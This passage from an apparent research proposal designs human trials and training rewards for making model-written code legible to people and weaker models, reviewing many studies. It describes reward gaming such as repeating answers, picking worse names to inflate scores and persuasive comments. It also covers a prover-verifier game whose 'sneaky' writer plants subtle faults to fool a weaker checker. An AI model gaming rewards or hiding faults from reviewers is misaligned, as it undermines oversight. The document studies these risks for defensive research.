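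All eight methods in the study were 18 to 22 lines long and used only standard Java types, and the researchers removed the comments. So the study also can't show whether comments help, or how people cope with a change that spans several files.

A more basic problem for a legibility trial is that the eight methods did different things (one checks whether a project name is valid, and another works out an angle from coordinates), while the trial would compare versions of the same program. A measure that picks up the difference between checking a name and doing trigonometry might miss the difference between two ways of checking a name. A pilot could check this by testing people on ordinary programs and deliberately obscured copies. If prediction times and scores don't differ between the two, they won't detect subtler differences.

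### Time limits

In *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) left out time as a measure of understanding because it depends so much on the person. In one dataset they used, times ranged from 3 to 1,649 seconds. This is compatible with the findings of Arvan and colleagues, who averaged over 44 students in a supervised room and found lower, more variable correlations for individual students.

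Their students also got faster with practice. With each successive method, they took about seven seconds less to predict the output, or roughly 50 seconds less on the last method than on the first, with no significant loss of accuracy. A trial should therefore show programs in random order.

A time limit avoids some of these problems. If people have, say, two minutes to predict an output, slow reading lowers the share of correct answers, so that share reflects both speed and accuracy. A time limit also gives no credit for guessing quickly. Kirchner and colleagues set a limit of 45 seconds for mathematics solutions. For code, a pilot study could find the limit at which people get about 60% right on programs from correctness-only training, so that scores can rise or fall.

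### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand a program is quick, but their answers are often wrong. The data that De Silva and colleagues reanalysed include 440 readings of Java methods by 50 students and 13 professional developers. After each reading, the reader said whether they had understood the method, then answered three questions about it. In the 304 cases where readers said they had understood, they answered all three questions correctly in only 77 and got at least two wrong in 89.

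Readers mostly erred by claiming to understand methods they didn't understand. Nobody who said they didn't understand a method answered all three questions correctly. A "no" was therefore more informative than a "yes", and training that only made code look familiar could produce many more "yes" answers without improving understanding.

People may judge code more consistently when they compare two programs than when they rate one. Two people can mean different things by "4 out of 5" and still agree about which program is clearer. De Silva and colleagues trained and prompted various models to predict human measures of comprehensibility from code. The models improved on simple guessing by at most 33.4% on average when predicting the score of a single snippet. They did better at predicting which of two snippets people found easier, beating simple guessing in 96.8% of the set-ups that pooled readers'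 judgements, by up to 159.8%. Comparative judgements therefore seem to depend more consistently on the code, though a predictable judgement can still be wrong.

The human check by Robeyns and Aitchison was a comparison of this kind. Their annotators saw the two programs in random order and did not significantly favour either position. The 95% confidence interval for their preference was 71.6% to 84.3%. This is a sound way to measure preference, and a trial could copy it, but it would spoil a test of understanding because someone who sees both versions of `days_in_month` can use the clear one to answer questions about the obscure one. Each person should therefore answer scored questions about only one version of a program, and compare versions of other programs at the end.

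### Understanding after working with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used several of these measures at once. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a browser-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half the students worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their files and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

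The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features, with only the chatbot to help. The researchers had not told them in advance about the questions or the second task.

The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately but understood their code less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The size of the gap depended on the question:

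| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap by far was in recognising one's own code, probably largely because of who typed it. The groups scored the same on questions about the effect of a change, which are the closest to output prediction. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, though scores of about 75% left some room for a difference. The study is good evidence that handing over the writing weakens people's knowledge of their own code. It is weaker evidence about how well people understand code they are reading for the first time, which is what a legibility reward is meant to improve.

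The second task shows why a trial needs more than one measure. Both groups extended their programs about equally well, even though the agent's users understood theirs less. In a statistical model of the results, those users gained about 18 percentage points on the second task from starting with a more complete program and lost about 20 from their poorer understanding. In a legibility trial, the programs should all pass the same tests before anyone modifies them, so that better starting code can't hide poorer understanding.

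The students' self-ratings were more accurate than those in the data on Java methods. Their ratings of how well they understood their code explained about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores, and their ratings of how easily they could extend it explained about a fifth of the variation in their performance on the second task. Many preferred the agent even though its users reported weaker understanding.

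Among the study's 27 agent users, those whose JavaScript file had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments scored higher on comprehension. This is weak evidence for rewarding brevity, because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers did not assign anyone to shorter or longer code. Students who directed the agent more closely may have ended up with both shorter code and a better memory of it. A short file is also easier to remember, and the students answered largely from memory. Two of them said that comments had made their code easier to extend.

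A trial should record each program's length and its share of comments instead of assuming that either is good or bad. Researchers can also give another group of readers the same programs without comments. If a gain in understanding disappears for that group, it came from the comments and not from the code.

### Changing code that someone else wrote

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing experiment on modifying code. First, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. Then 75 other developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. Most participants were professionals, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

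The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code, so the result is compatible with a large speedup, no effect or a moderate slowdown. The researchers also found no significant difference in the quality of the extended code.

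Part of the trouble was that the second phase had too few participants. The plan called for 128, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75, the chance was about 57%, and about 17% for a small effect. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. Timing was also a problem, because 73 of the 151 participants across both phases took breaks, so the researchers had to replace many recorded times with participants' own estimates.

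The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so the "AI" code came from developers using assistants. It is mainly useful here as a warning about design. Ten short questions in a supervised hour give ten measurements per person, each less noisy than the single one from a two-hour task done at home. A trial can still include a small modification task with a time limit and hidden tests.

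Readers have to make that modification without an AI that can do it for them. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they worked faster and their code passed more tests, but their scores on questions about the application did not improve significantly. They had also had more time to learn the application by the second task, which should have raised their scores. The study is small, but it is a clear reason not to treat a finished change as proof of understanding when an assistant has helped.

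Banning AI makes it harder to recruit participants. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that developers were increasingly declining to join its productivity study because they did not want to work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also affected who took part. Developers who decline may differ from those who take part, for instance by relying more on AI and reading less code themselves. Balepur and colleagues compromised by using a chatbot that could explain syntax but would not write the solution. A trial could offer everyone this limited help, keep sessions short and pay professionals close to their usual rate.

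### The arms of the trial

The trial needs four arms, that is, four sources of programs for people to read:

| Arm | Reward during training | Instruction when writing the test programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Tests | Solve the problem |
| Weaker reader | Tests and the weaker reader's success | Solve the problem |
| Static quality score | Tests and automatic style checks | Solve the problem |
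| Readability instruction | Tests | Solve the problem in code that people can easily read |

All the models start from the same weights and train on the same problems with the same tests. The readability instruction is given to the correctness-only model, so that arm needs no extra training. It is also the toughest comparison in practice, because if a sentence in the prompt helps people as much as training with the weaker reader does, there is little reason to do that training. The static quality score provides a similar comparison, since style checkers are faster and cheaper to run than a second language model.

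Differences in accuracy could distort the comparison. A model that solves fewer problems may solve only the easy ones, whose programs are easier to read. People should therefore read programs for problems that every arm solved, with one passing program drawn at random from each arm. The researchers should report how many problems this rule excludes and how accurate each arm is on the full set. They should also save each model at several points in training so they can compare arms at equal accuracy, which the mathematics experiment did not do. Programs from the starting model would be a useful fifth arm if the budget allows, since legibility in that experiment never rose above the starting level.

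Participants should not know which arm of the trial a program came from. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eye movements as they reviewed Python files written entirely by people, with some parts falsely labelled as the work of a language model. Different participants saw the same parts with and without the label. The label affected how long they spent on the code but not how closely they examined it. Every program in a legibility trial comes from a model, so researchers can tell participants that and hide only the arm.

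The same automatic formatter should lay out every program. Layout affects reading, but a formatter can easily fix it after training, so better layout shouldn't count as a benefit of the reward.

Each participant then reads ten programs for ten different problems and predicts one output for each within the time limit. The share of correct predictions is the main result. Afterwards, participants make one small modification to a program and compare a few pairs of programs side by side. If people prefer the programs written for weaker models but predict their outputs no more accurately, the training has only made the programs more appealing.

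Beginners and professionals need separate analyses. About 90% of the comprehension studies from 2010 to 2019 included students, and Arvan and colleagues argue that students are good enough if the measure is reliable, because the students' prediction times ranked the methods in nearly the same order as the experts did. But agreement about which program is harder doesn't show that a change in style helps both groups equally. Arvan and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking research which found that beginners tend to read code from top to bottom, while experts jump to the relevant parts, so a comment on every line might help a beginner and slow an expert down. If it raised one group's score by ten points and lowered the other's by ten, a combined analysis of two equal groups would show no effect.

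### How many people it takes

Suppose people predict 60% of outputs correctly for correctness-only programs, and the trial should detect a rise to 70% for weaker-reader programs. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of independent answers per arm:

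n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

Ten answers from one person are not independent, because a good programmer tends to get most of them right. If the correlation between two answers by the same person is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

This gives about 671 answers per arm, or 68 people giving ten answers each. Four arms need 272 people, and running the full trial once with beginners and once with professionals needs 544.

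These figures depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | People per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| Correlation within a person is 0.2 | 99 |
| Stricter threshold to allow for three comparisons | 90 |
| Rise from 65% to 70% | 261 |

The third row applies if the researchers want to compare the weaker-reader arm with each of the other three and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. It would not apply if they named one main comparison in advance. A pilot would give a better estimate of the correlation.

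The trial can be much smaller if everyone reads programs from all four arms, with each program solving a different problem. Differences in ability then affect each arm equally and largely cancel out. With a correlation of 0.1, each arm needs about 318 answers, so 106 people giving 12 answers each would be enough for all four arms. Reading clear programs may teach people habits that help them with the obscure ones, which would shrink the measured difference. Randomizing the order in which each person reads the programs limits this effect but can't remove it.

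The number of programs matters as much as the number of people. If the 671 answers in each arm cover only 20 programs, each program gets about 34 answers, and a few unusually clear or confusing programs can decide the result. If answers about the same program had a correlation of 0.05 after allowing for the difficulty of the problem, that alone would multiply the required number of answers by about 2.6. With 100 programs per arm and about seven answers each, the factor would be about 1.3. Programs are easier to get than readers, so the trial should use many programs and ask only a few people about each.

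The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to work around, because an instruction to write readable code may provide part of the benefit of training with a weaker reader. The difference between those two arms could well be closer to five points than ten, and detecting a five-point difference would take almost four times as many people as detecting a ten-point one. A trial with 68 people per arm could therefore show that training with a weaker reader is much better than training on tests alone, but leave open whether it is better than asking for readable code in the prompt.

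## Rewarding code that a weaker model can explain

A computer can't easily grade a free-form explanation, so a reward for explaining code needs a version of the task with checkable answers. The weaker model can predict the program's outputs, answer set questions about its behaviour, or describe it in words that a model then uses to rebuild the code. Only programs that pass their tests need to be scored this way. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* similarly recommends making preference-based rewards conditional on correct execution where possible.

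### Predicting outputs

1. The writer produces a program, and a computer runs the tests.
2. The computer draws ten new inputs and runs the program on each to get the right outputs.
3. The weaker reader sees the program and one input at a time. It can't run anything, and it writes down the output it expects.
4. S is the share of predictions that match.

The answers come from the program itself, even for inputs that the problem statement doesn't mention. At ten short replies per program, a run with 80,000 programs produces 800,000 replies.

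This score misses purpose. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a model's step-by-step trace of a function that gives the same results as this one:

```python
def f(n):
    power = 1
    while power <= n:
        power = power * 2
    return power - 1
```

The trace doubles the starting value of 1 until it reaches 16 and correctly gives 15 for `f(14)`. A reader can produce this trace without noticing that, for positive n, the function returns the smallest number at or above n whose binary digits are all ones.

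A reader can also get a single prediction right by luck. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) varied the inputs to each program slightly and found that models were often right on some and wrong on others. Here `f(15)` is also 15, but a reader who thinks the function returns the next such number would say 31. A stricter score gives credit only when the reader is right on every input in a group of neighbouring inputs. A reader with an independent 80% chance of being right on each of four inputs would get credit only 41% of the time.

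The score also depends on how complicated the code is. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026), DeepSeek-Coder-V2 predicted 93.5% of outputs correctly for simple Python functions but 52.8% for functions with many branches, deep nesting or dense symbols. Discouraging needless branches would probably help people too. But a loop that runs a thousand times is hard to trace even if its code is clear, so a writer might replace it with a long table of answers.

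Developers already use output prediction as a reward, but they reward the model that makes the predictions, as in *CodeBoost* (2025). This trains the model to read code better but doesn't change the code. *CodeBoost* also rewards correct predictions of error messages, which is worth borrowing because an input that crashes the program can then still make a useful question.

### Answering questions about behaviour

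Questions can cover things that a single output doesn't show, such as whether a function alters the list it receives. The weaker model gets the program and the questions, and S is the share it answers correctly. A stronger model could write the questions and the answer key, but the key would include any mistakes it made. Questions about required behaviour can be reused for every correct program for the same problem, but the weaker model may be able to answer them without reading the code. Questions about how a program works have to be written separately for each one.

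*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* gave models the multiple-choice questions from the Java data that De Silva and colleagues reanalysed. The models answered three questions per method, 50 times each in each of four runs, with the correct option in a different position in each run. That is 600 answers per method. At that rate, 80,000 programs would require 48 million answers, so a training run would have to sample far fewer.

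The researchers then checked whether the methods a model understood were the ones people understood. They report partial agreement, with a best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 72.7%. But their tables show that labelling every method "understandable" would score 72.6%. The models got between 46.6% and 58.6% on a measure of how well their scores separate the two kinds of method, where guessing gives 50%. These results are weak evidence that a model's answers can pick out code that people understand, although agreement was closer for professional developers than for students. The study also compared different methods with one another, while a reward would compare different programs for the same problem.

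Models have been rewarded for writing text that helps another model answer questions, but not for writing code that does so. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a speaker model earned a reward when a listener model read its message and answered questions correctly, as measured by word overlap with the right answer. A reward for code would likewise shape what the weaker model reads, but unlike the speaker's message, a program also has to run.

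### Rebuilding the program from a description

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, introduced the round trip as a way to evaluate code models without hand-written benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. A model reads a piece of code and describes it in at most 128 characters.
2. The description replaces the code in the file, as a to-do comment.
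3. The model writes new code from the comment and the surrounding lines.
4. A computer runs the existing tests on the result.

Round-trip correctness is the share of rebuilt programs that pass. Allamanis and colleagues usually sampled three descriptions and rebuilt the code once from each. In one example, the original code discarded an old item's count when a window of recent items was full. One description left out the condition that the window be full, and another was wrong. Only the code rebuilt from the third description passed, so the score was 1/3.

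Rewarding a writer this way would mean having the weaker reader describe the code and a fixed model rebuild it from the description. The existing tests can check the rebuilt code, so nobody has to write an answer key. Five round trips require five descriptions, five new programs and five test runs, which usually use more compute than ten short predictions.

The round trip misses whatever the tests don't check. When Allamanis and colleagues sampled code from open-source projects, they discarded about 40% of the samples because deleting the code didn't change the test results. When a round trip fails, either the description or the rebuilding may be at fault. A stronger rebuilder makes fewer mistakes but fills more gaps from its own knowledge. It would write a correct `days_in_month` from "returns the number of days in a month", even though that description doesn't mention leap years.

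This limits what a successful round trip can prove. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a study of hardware-design code, contains a theorem that if a round trip is certain to preserve meaning, each of its two steps is too. The theorem relies on assumptions about the two models, and its conclusion doesn't hold for a rebuilder that supplies the leap-year rule itself.

### Subtracting what the reader could guess

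Suppose the weaker reader writes five descriptions of a program and three of them lead to passing code, for a score of 0.6. The reader then writes five more after seeing only the function's name and signature (the line that lists its inputs), and two of these lead to passing code. The body of the code has therefore earned

0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Allamanis and colleagues call this difference the lift. Their baseline replaced the description with the uninformative comment "TODO: Implement." On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, subtracting the baseline changed the order of the models:

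| Model | Round-trip correctness | Lift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini v1 Pro | 34.8% | 19.6 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31.7% | 20.7 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 3.7 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 18.3% | 9.8 |

Gemini Nano 2 did slightly better than PaLM 2-S* on the round trip, but its descriptions contributed less than half as much. Its average lift was higher on open-source projects, at 7.0 points. The researchers suggest that HumanEval's function signatures, such as one for `is_palindrome`, already reveal much of what the code should do.

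Whether subtracting the baseline affects training depends on how the algorithm compares programs. If it compares a group of programs for the same problem, and the problem fixes the name and signature, they all have the same baseline. Subtracting a baseline of 0.4 from each score also lowers the group mean by 0.4, so the advantages stay the same. If the algorithm compares scores across problems, the subtraction changes the update. Without it, programs that are easy to guess from their name and signature would look well written.

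The baseline is useful even when it cancels out, because it shows which problems the writer can learn from. If the reader succeeds 95% of the time without the code, scores within a group will differ mostly by chance, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies those differences. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which all or none of the candidates succeed and every advantage is zero.

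If the writer chooses the function's name, subtracting the baseline can do harm:

| Version | Score with the code | Score from name and signature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function named `days_in_month` | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Same body, function named `f` | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The worse name makes the program harder to explain but more than doubles the reward. To avoid this, the problem statement should specify the name and signature. Names inside the body would still count towards the score.

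Five samples are also too few to measure a difference of 0.2. With five descriptions on each side, the standard error of that difference is about 0.31. Researchers can measure a shared baseline once per problem with many samples, but the score with the code would still have a standard error of about 0.22.

### Round trips as a training reward

*BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the round trip as a reward for reinforcement learning. A single model reads existing code, writes eight descriptions of it, and rebuilds the code from each valid description. The reward for rebuilding is the similarity between the new code and the original. The reward for describing is that similarity multiplied by a format score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

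The training improved the model's own programming. A model with 3 billion parameters solved none of a set of Ruby problems before training and 10.6% afterward. Training only the rebuilding step raised the score to just 1.9%, so learning to write better descriptions accounted for most of the gain. The descriptions also became more detailed. For a function that logs a user in, the original model gave only a general statement, while the trained one listed each step, from visiting the login page to clicking the button.

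This method never changes the original code, so it doesn't make that code more legible. It also scores the rebuilt code by its similarity to the original instead of by tests, which could penalize a correct rebuild. If a reader understood the one-line `days_in_month` and the rebuilder produced the clear version, the two versions would agree on every valid month but might look very different. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* found that using similarity as a reward for ordinary code generation often improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on another.

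Xu and colleagues don't subtract a baseline either. Their descriptions must include the function's signature and an example of its input and output, which may be enough to rebuild some programs. The algorithm standardises rewards across many programs, so descriptions of easily guessed code can get a high reward whatever their quality.

Allamanis and colleagues warned that a model trained on round-trip correctness could learn to repeat the code instead of describing it. Freezing the weaker reader prevents it from learning this, though the writer could still put a ready-made description in a comment. The rebuilder should stay frozen too. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) trained two copies of a small language model together, one to send messages of eight symbols with no English meaning and the other to act on them. When the sender and receiver are both trained,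 rewarding only success does not push them toward language that people can read.

### Rewarding a teacher for a student's success

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model to explain solutions to another model. The teacher receives a problem, usually in mathematics or coding, together with its correct solution, and writes an explanation that connects them. The reward has two parts:

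reward = (probability the student gives the solution) − λ × (distance from what the student expects)

The first part uses the log probability that the student model assigns to the solution after reading the explanation. The second measures how far the teacher's wording departs from what the student would predict from the problem alone. It penalises steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

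After training on the explanations, students averaged 49.5% on three mathematics and science benchmarks, up from 39.2%. Students trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, averaged 46.6%. Without the second part of the reward, the teacher learned simply to repeat the solution, and its students averaged 34.1%, lower than before training.

Any reward based on a reader's success risks the same failure, because handing over the answer is often easier than explaining it. But the experiment differs from rewarding code in several ways. Only the text beside the solution changes. The student used to compute the reward was about as large as the teacher, so it wasn't a weaker reader. Cetin and colleagues also measured what students learned from training on thousands of explanations, not whether they could follow a particular one.

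For code, the second part of their reward would favour programs that the weaker model might have written. That could encourage familiar idioms, which people would probably also recognise, or that model's quirks.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for explaining itself in a way that lets a reader predict what it will do. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's written reasoning and its answer to a question, then predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. Suppose the user hints that the answer is "no", and the model says "no" while admitting in its reasoning that it is deferring to the user. The simulator can then predict that the model would answer "yes" without the hint.

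Hase and Potts compare this simulator with one that sees the answer but not the reasoning. Training improved predictions by about 35 points when the change removed a hint, but by only about 2 points for more general changes. On two of the four datasets with general changes, the simulator without the reasoning also improved, which means the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from the explanations.

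A code writer could do the same by making its programs behave more conventionally. This would help people, but it would not raise a score that subtracts the baseline, so researchers should record both the raw score and the difference.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a model so that its account of which requests it refuses would match what it does. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

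gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the worked example above, this gives 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. Training the explanations to fit the behaviour raised the gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Training the behaviour to fit the explanations lowered it to −0.29, so an outside model predicted less accurately with the explanation than without it.

Training the behaviour is the closer parallel to rewarding code, because it changes the thing that needs explaining. It helped on at least one test, in which an outside model used the explanations to write requests that the trained model should refuse. The trained model refused 62% of them, up from 36%, compared with 92% after training the explanations. The parallel is still loose, because the model being trained acted as its own judge, while the weaker reader in the proposal is a separate model.

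What helps one reader may not help others. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), trained explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones. Their confident, specific predictions were often wrong, which misled the simulators. Code has an advantage here because a program's instructions determine what it does, so they can't misrepresent its behaviour, though names and comments can.

### When the purpose is obvious but the edges are not

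The name `days_in_month` makes the function's purpose clear, but not what it returns for month 13. Both models in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* did best on questions about a function's purpose and worst on questions about edge cases. A score based on questions about purpose would therefore be high for both versions of the function, and the writer would learn nothing about the difference between them. Summaries have the same weakness and are also a poor test of people's understanding.

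A round trip detects the problem only if the tests include edge cases. If they cover only months 1 to 12, a rebuilt function that rejects month 13 passes, even though both original versions return a number for month 13. Researchers could instead run the original and rebuilt programs on the same unusual inputs and compare the results. The description would then have to mention those inputs, which may not fit within a limit of 128 characters.

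Pres and colleagues found a similar problem with refusals. When the training data contained only requests that a model would accept, a vague rule could score as well as a precise one, because no example tested where the rule stopped applying. They recommend adding examples from both sides of the boundary between requests the model would accept and requests it would refuse.

Output prediction is the best score for this case, as long as enough of the inputs are unusual. If nine of ten inputs are ordinary dates, a reader who knows the calendar scores 0.9 without seeing the code, so even a perfectly clear program can add only 0.1. If five of the ten are out of range, it can add up to 0.5. One way to find useful inputs is to keep those the reader gets wrong when given only the function's name and signature. Hase and Potts did something similar when they chose changed questions on which the simulator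 and the model disagreed.

Questions can also test edge cases, but only those their author thought of. With output prediction, a computer can try thousands of inputs and get the right answer to each by running the program. The writer might respond by adding an explicit check that rejects months outside 1 to 12, which would also make the function's behaviour clear to people. If callers depend on the old behaviour, the tests need to cover it.

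## Rewarding code that a weaker model can verify

Before approving a change, a reviewer has to judge whether the code is correct, not just understand what it does. A weaker model that verifies code has to make the same judgement. Kirchner and colleagues used this task for mathematics, so their prover-verifier game is the natural starting point.

### The game with programs

Each part of the mathematics game has a counterpart for code:

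| Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|
| Word problem | Specification, a written description of what the program should do |
| Known answer | Hidden tests, which neither model sees |
| Helpful role: a convincing correct solution | A convincing program that passes every hidden test |
| Sneaky role: a convincing wrong solution | A convincing program with a subtle fault that fails at least one test |
| Checker's score for the solution | Reader's score for the program, given without running it |

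The reader can give its score in a single word. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a model sees a problem and a program, must answer "yes" or "no" to whether the program is correct, and the researchers record the probability of its answer. Here the score v can be the probability of "yes". The reader's loss, which its training reduces, is

loss = −ln v if the program passes the hidden tests

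loss = −ln(1 − v) if it fails

averaged over equal numbers of programs from the two roles. A score of 0.9 costs the reader 0.11 if the program passes and 2.30 if it fails.

The reader then stays fixed while the writer trains. If P is 1 for a program that passes every hidden test and 0 for any other, the writer's reward is

helpful reward = P + λ × v

sneaky reward = (1 − P) + λ × v

When λ is below 1, a program that fits its role always earns a higher reward than one that doesn't. In mathematics, training worked less well with a reward that always kept this ordering than with one that sometimes broke it, so both are probably worth trying.

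The sneaky writer almost has to know the correct program to write a convincing wrong one. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* removes the same difficulty in mathematics by giving the sneaky role the true answer. For code, the designer can give the sneaky writer a program that has passed the tests and ask it to plant a fault. The faulty copy then has the same style as the original, so the reader can't use style to tell them apart. But planted faults are mostly small coding mistakes, while real programs also go wrong because the writer misread the specification, so some sneaky programs should be written from scratch.

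### One fault and two correct programs

Here is a function that returns a date's position in the year, so that 1 February is day 32:

```python
def day_of_year(y, m, d):
    k = 1 if y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0) else 2
    return 275 * m // 9 - k * ((m + 9) // 12) + d - 30
```

And here is one that uses the `days_in_month` function from earlier:

```python
def day_of_year(year, month, day):
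    days_before = 0
    for earlier_month in range(1, month):
        days_before += days_in_month(year, earlier_month)
    return days_before + day
```

Both are correct. Suppose the sneaky writer changes the 9 in `(m + 9)` to 10, an off-by-one fault. The expression `(m + 9) // 12` is 0 in January and February and 1 from March onwards, but with a 10 it is 1 in February too. So the faulty copy returns 30 instead of 32 for 1 February 2023, though it is right in every other month.

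A reader that can't follow this arithmetic can't tell the formula from its faulty copy. If it sees both equally often, it does best by scoring each 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.69. Scoring both 0.9 would raise the average loss to 1.20. Suppose it scores the loop 0.9 because it can see that the function adds up the months before this one. With λ at 0.5, the helpful writer's reward is 1.25 for the formula and 1.45 for the loop, so training favours the loop.

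A fault is also harder to hide in the loop. If either limit in `range(1, month)` is off by one, the function is wrong for at least eleven months of the year, so almost any test will fail. The sneaky writer would have to put its fault somewhere else, such as in the leap-year rule.

A writer could also raise its score by claiming in a comment that the code handles every date. One defence is to subtract the score the reader gives a faulty copy of the code with the same comment, so the writer gains nothing from a comment that makes both copies equally convincing. If the reader gives the loop 0.9 and its faulty copy 0.1, the difference is 0.8. For the formula, the difference is 0 because the reader gives both copies the same score.

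### Tests are incomplete labels

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives the example of a function that should recognise prime numbers but is tested only on whether it returns true for 3. The line `return n == 3` passes that test. Formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets a specification, avoids this problem, but only if someone has written the specification in a formal language.

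The tests can miss the February fault in the same way. Ten dates drawn at random from a non-leap year will all fall outside February about 45% of the time. The faulty program then counts as correct, and a reader that notices the fault and gives a score of 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30. Training would teach that reader to accept the kinds of fault that the tests miss. If a test is itself wrong, the sneaky writer can earn full reward for a correct program that fails it, and the reader learns to reject good code.

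Both errors are common when models write the tests. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), programming experts reviewed a model's tests for 300 Python samples. They judged 21% of the tests correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the samples that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model wrote these tests from the problem description alone, the simplest of the study's three methods.

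A better method showed the model several candidate programs and asked it to write tests that at least one of them would fail. The game already produces suitable candidates, since every problem has programs from both roles. Adding more tests of the same quality is less useful. When Gureja and colleagues required programs to pass more than two such tests, their training data lost a disproportionate share of the harder problems.

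Correct programs can also take more forms than correct mathematics solutions. A checker can solve a word problem itself and compare the final number. If it writes its own `day_of_year`, it can't compare that with the formula as easily, because the two look nothing alike. It has to work out what the formula does, or it may reject the program for being unfamiliar, which could penalise a good but unusual solution.

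### What reading adds to running

If the reader could run programs, it could test both versions of `day_of_year` on a few dates and accept them without understanding either. Both would then get the same score, so training would not favor the loop.

Running code is often a better way to find faults than reading it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a security checker that relies mainly on what happens when the program runs. The stages that don't use a language model were right on 97.54% of labelled test cases, and adding a model as judge raised this to 98.68%. With GPT-5.2, the whole system cost $0.085 per example, compared with $1.227 for having the model judge the source code. The ban on running code therefore makes the reader a worse and more expensive tester, but its purpose is to make the score depend on how readable the code is.

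A reader can imitate a test by tracing the program instead of running it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models only to predict outputs, then used them to choose among other models' solutions. Their choices were only slightly worse than those made by running the same tests. Like the output-prediction reward, a score based on tracing would depend on the code but could fail to reflect the code's purpose.

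A model that reads code can find faults that the tests miss. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge short programs against written requirements without running them, and found that the models often rejected correct code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models, after first checking which programs were correct with the strongest public tests available. Farrag then searched for inputs that would make the rejected but supposedly correct programs fail, and found real defects in 79 programs that had passed those tests. In at least one case, the tests' own reference solution had the same defect.

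The labels were worse in the original study. The code meant to run one benchmark's tests defined them but never called them. That benchmark's 533 pairs of programs also covered only 91 distinct requirements, so one bad label could count against a model several times. When a reader trained on code confidently disagrees with the tests, the team training it should inspect the program.

### Letting the reader ask questions

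Hammond and Adam-Day ran the closest existing experiment on code. They took 4,877 programming problems, each with two solutions written by people, and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug in one of the two. The faulty program had to be valid Python and fail at least one test. The median bug changed seven characters. The researchers also removed all comments.

GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to accept or reject the program. They compared several protocols, including these:

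| Protocol | What the verifier gets |
|---|---|
| Single message | One argument for accepting the program, whether or not it is correct |
| Merlin–Arthur | One message from a helpful or an unhelpful prover, without knowing which |
| Debate | Answers from one prover arguing for acceptance and one arguing for rejection |
| Questions to one prover | Answers from a prover that always argues for acceptance |
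| Questions to two provers | Answers from two such provers, which can't confer during questioning |

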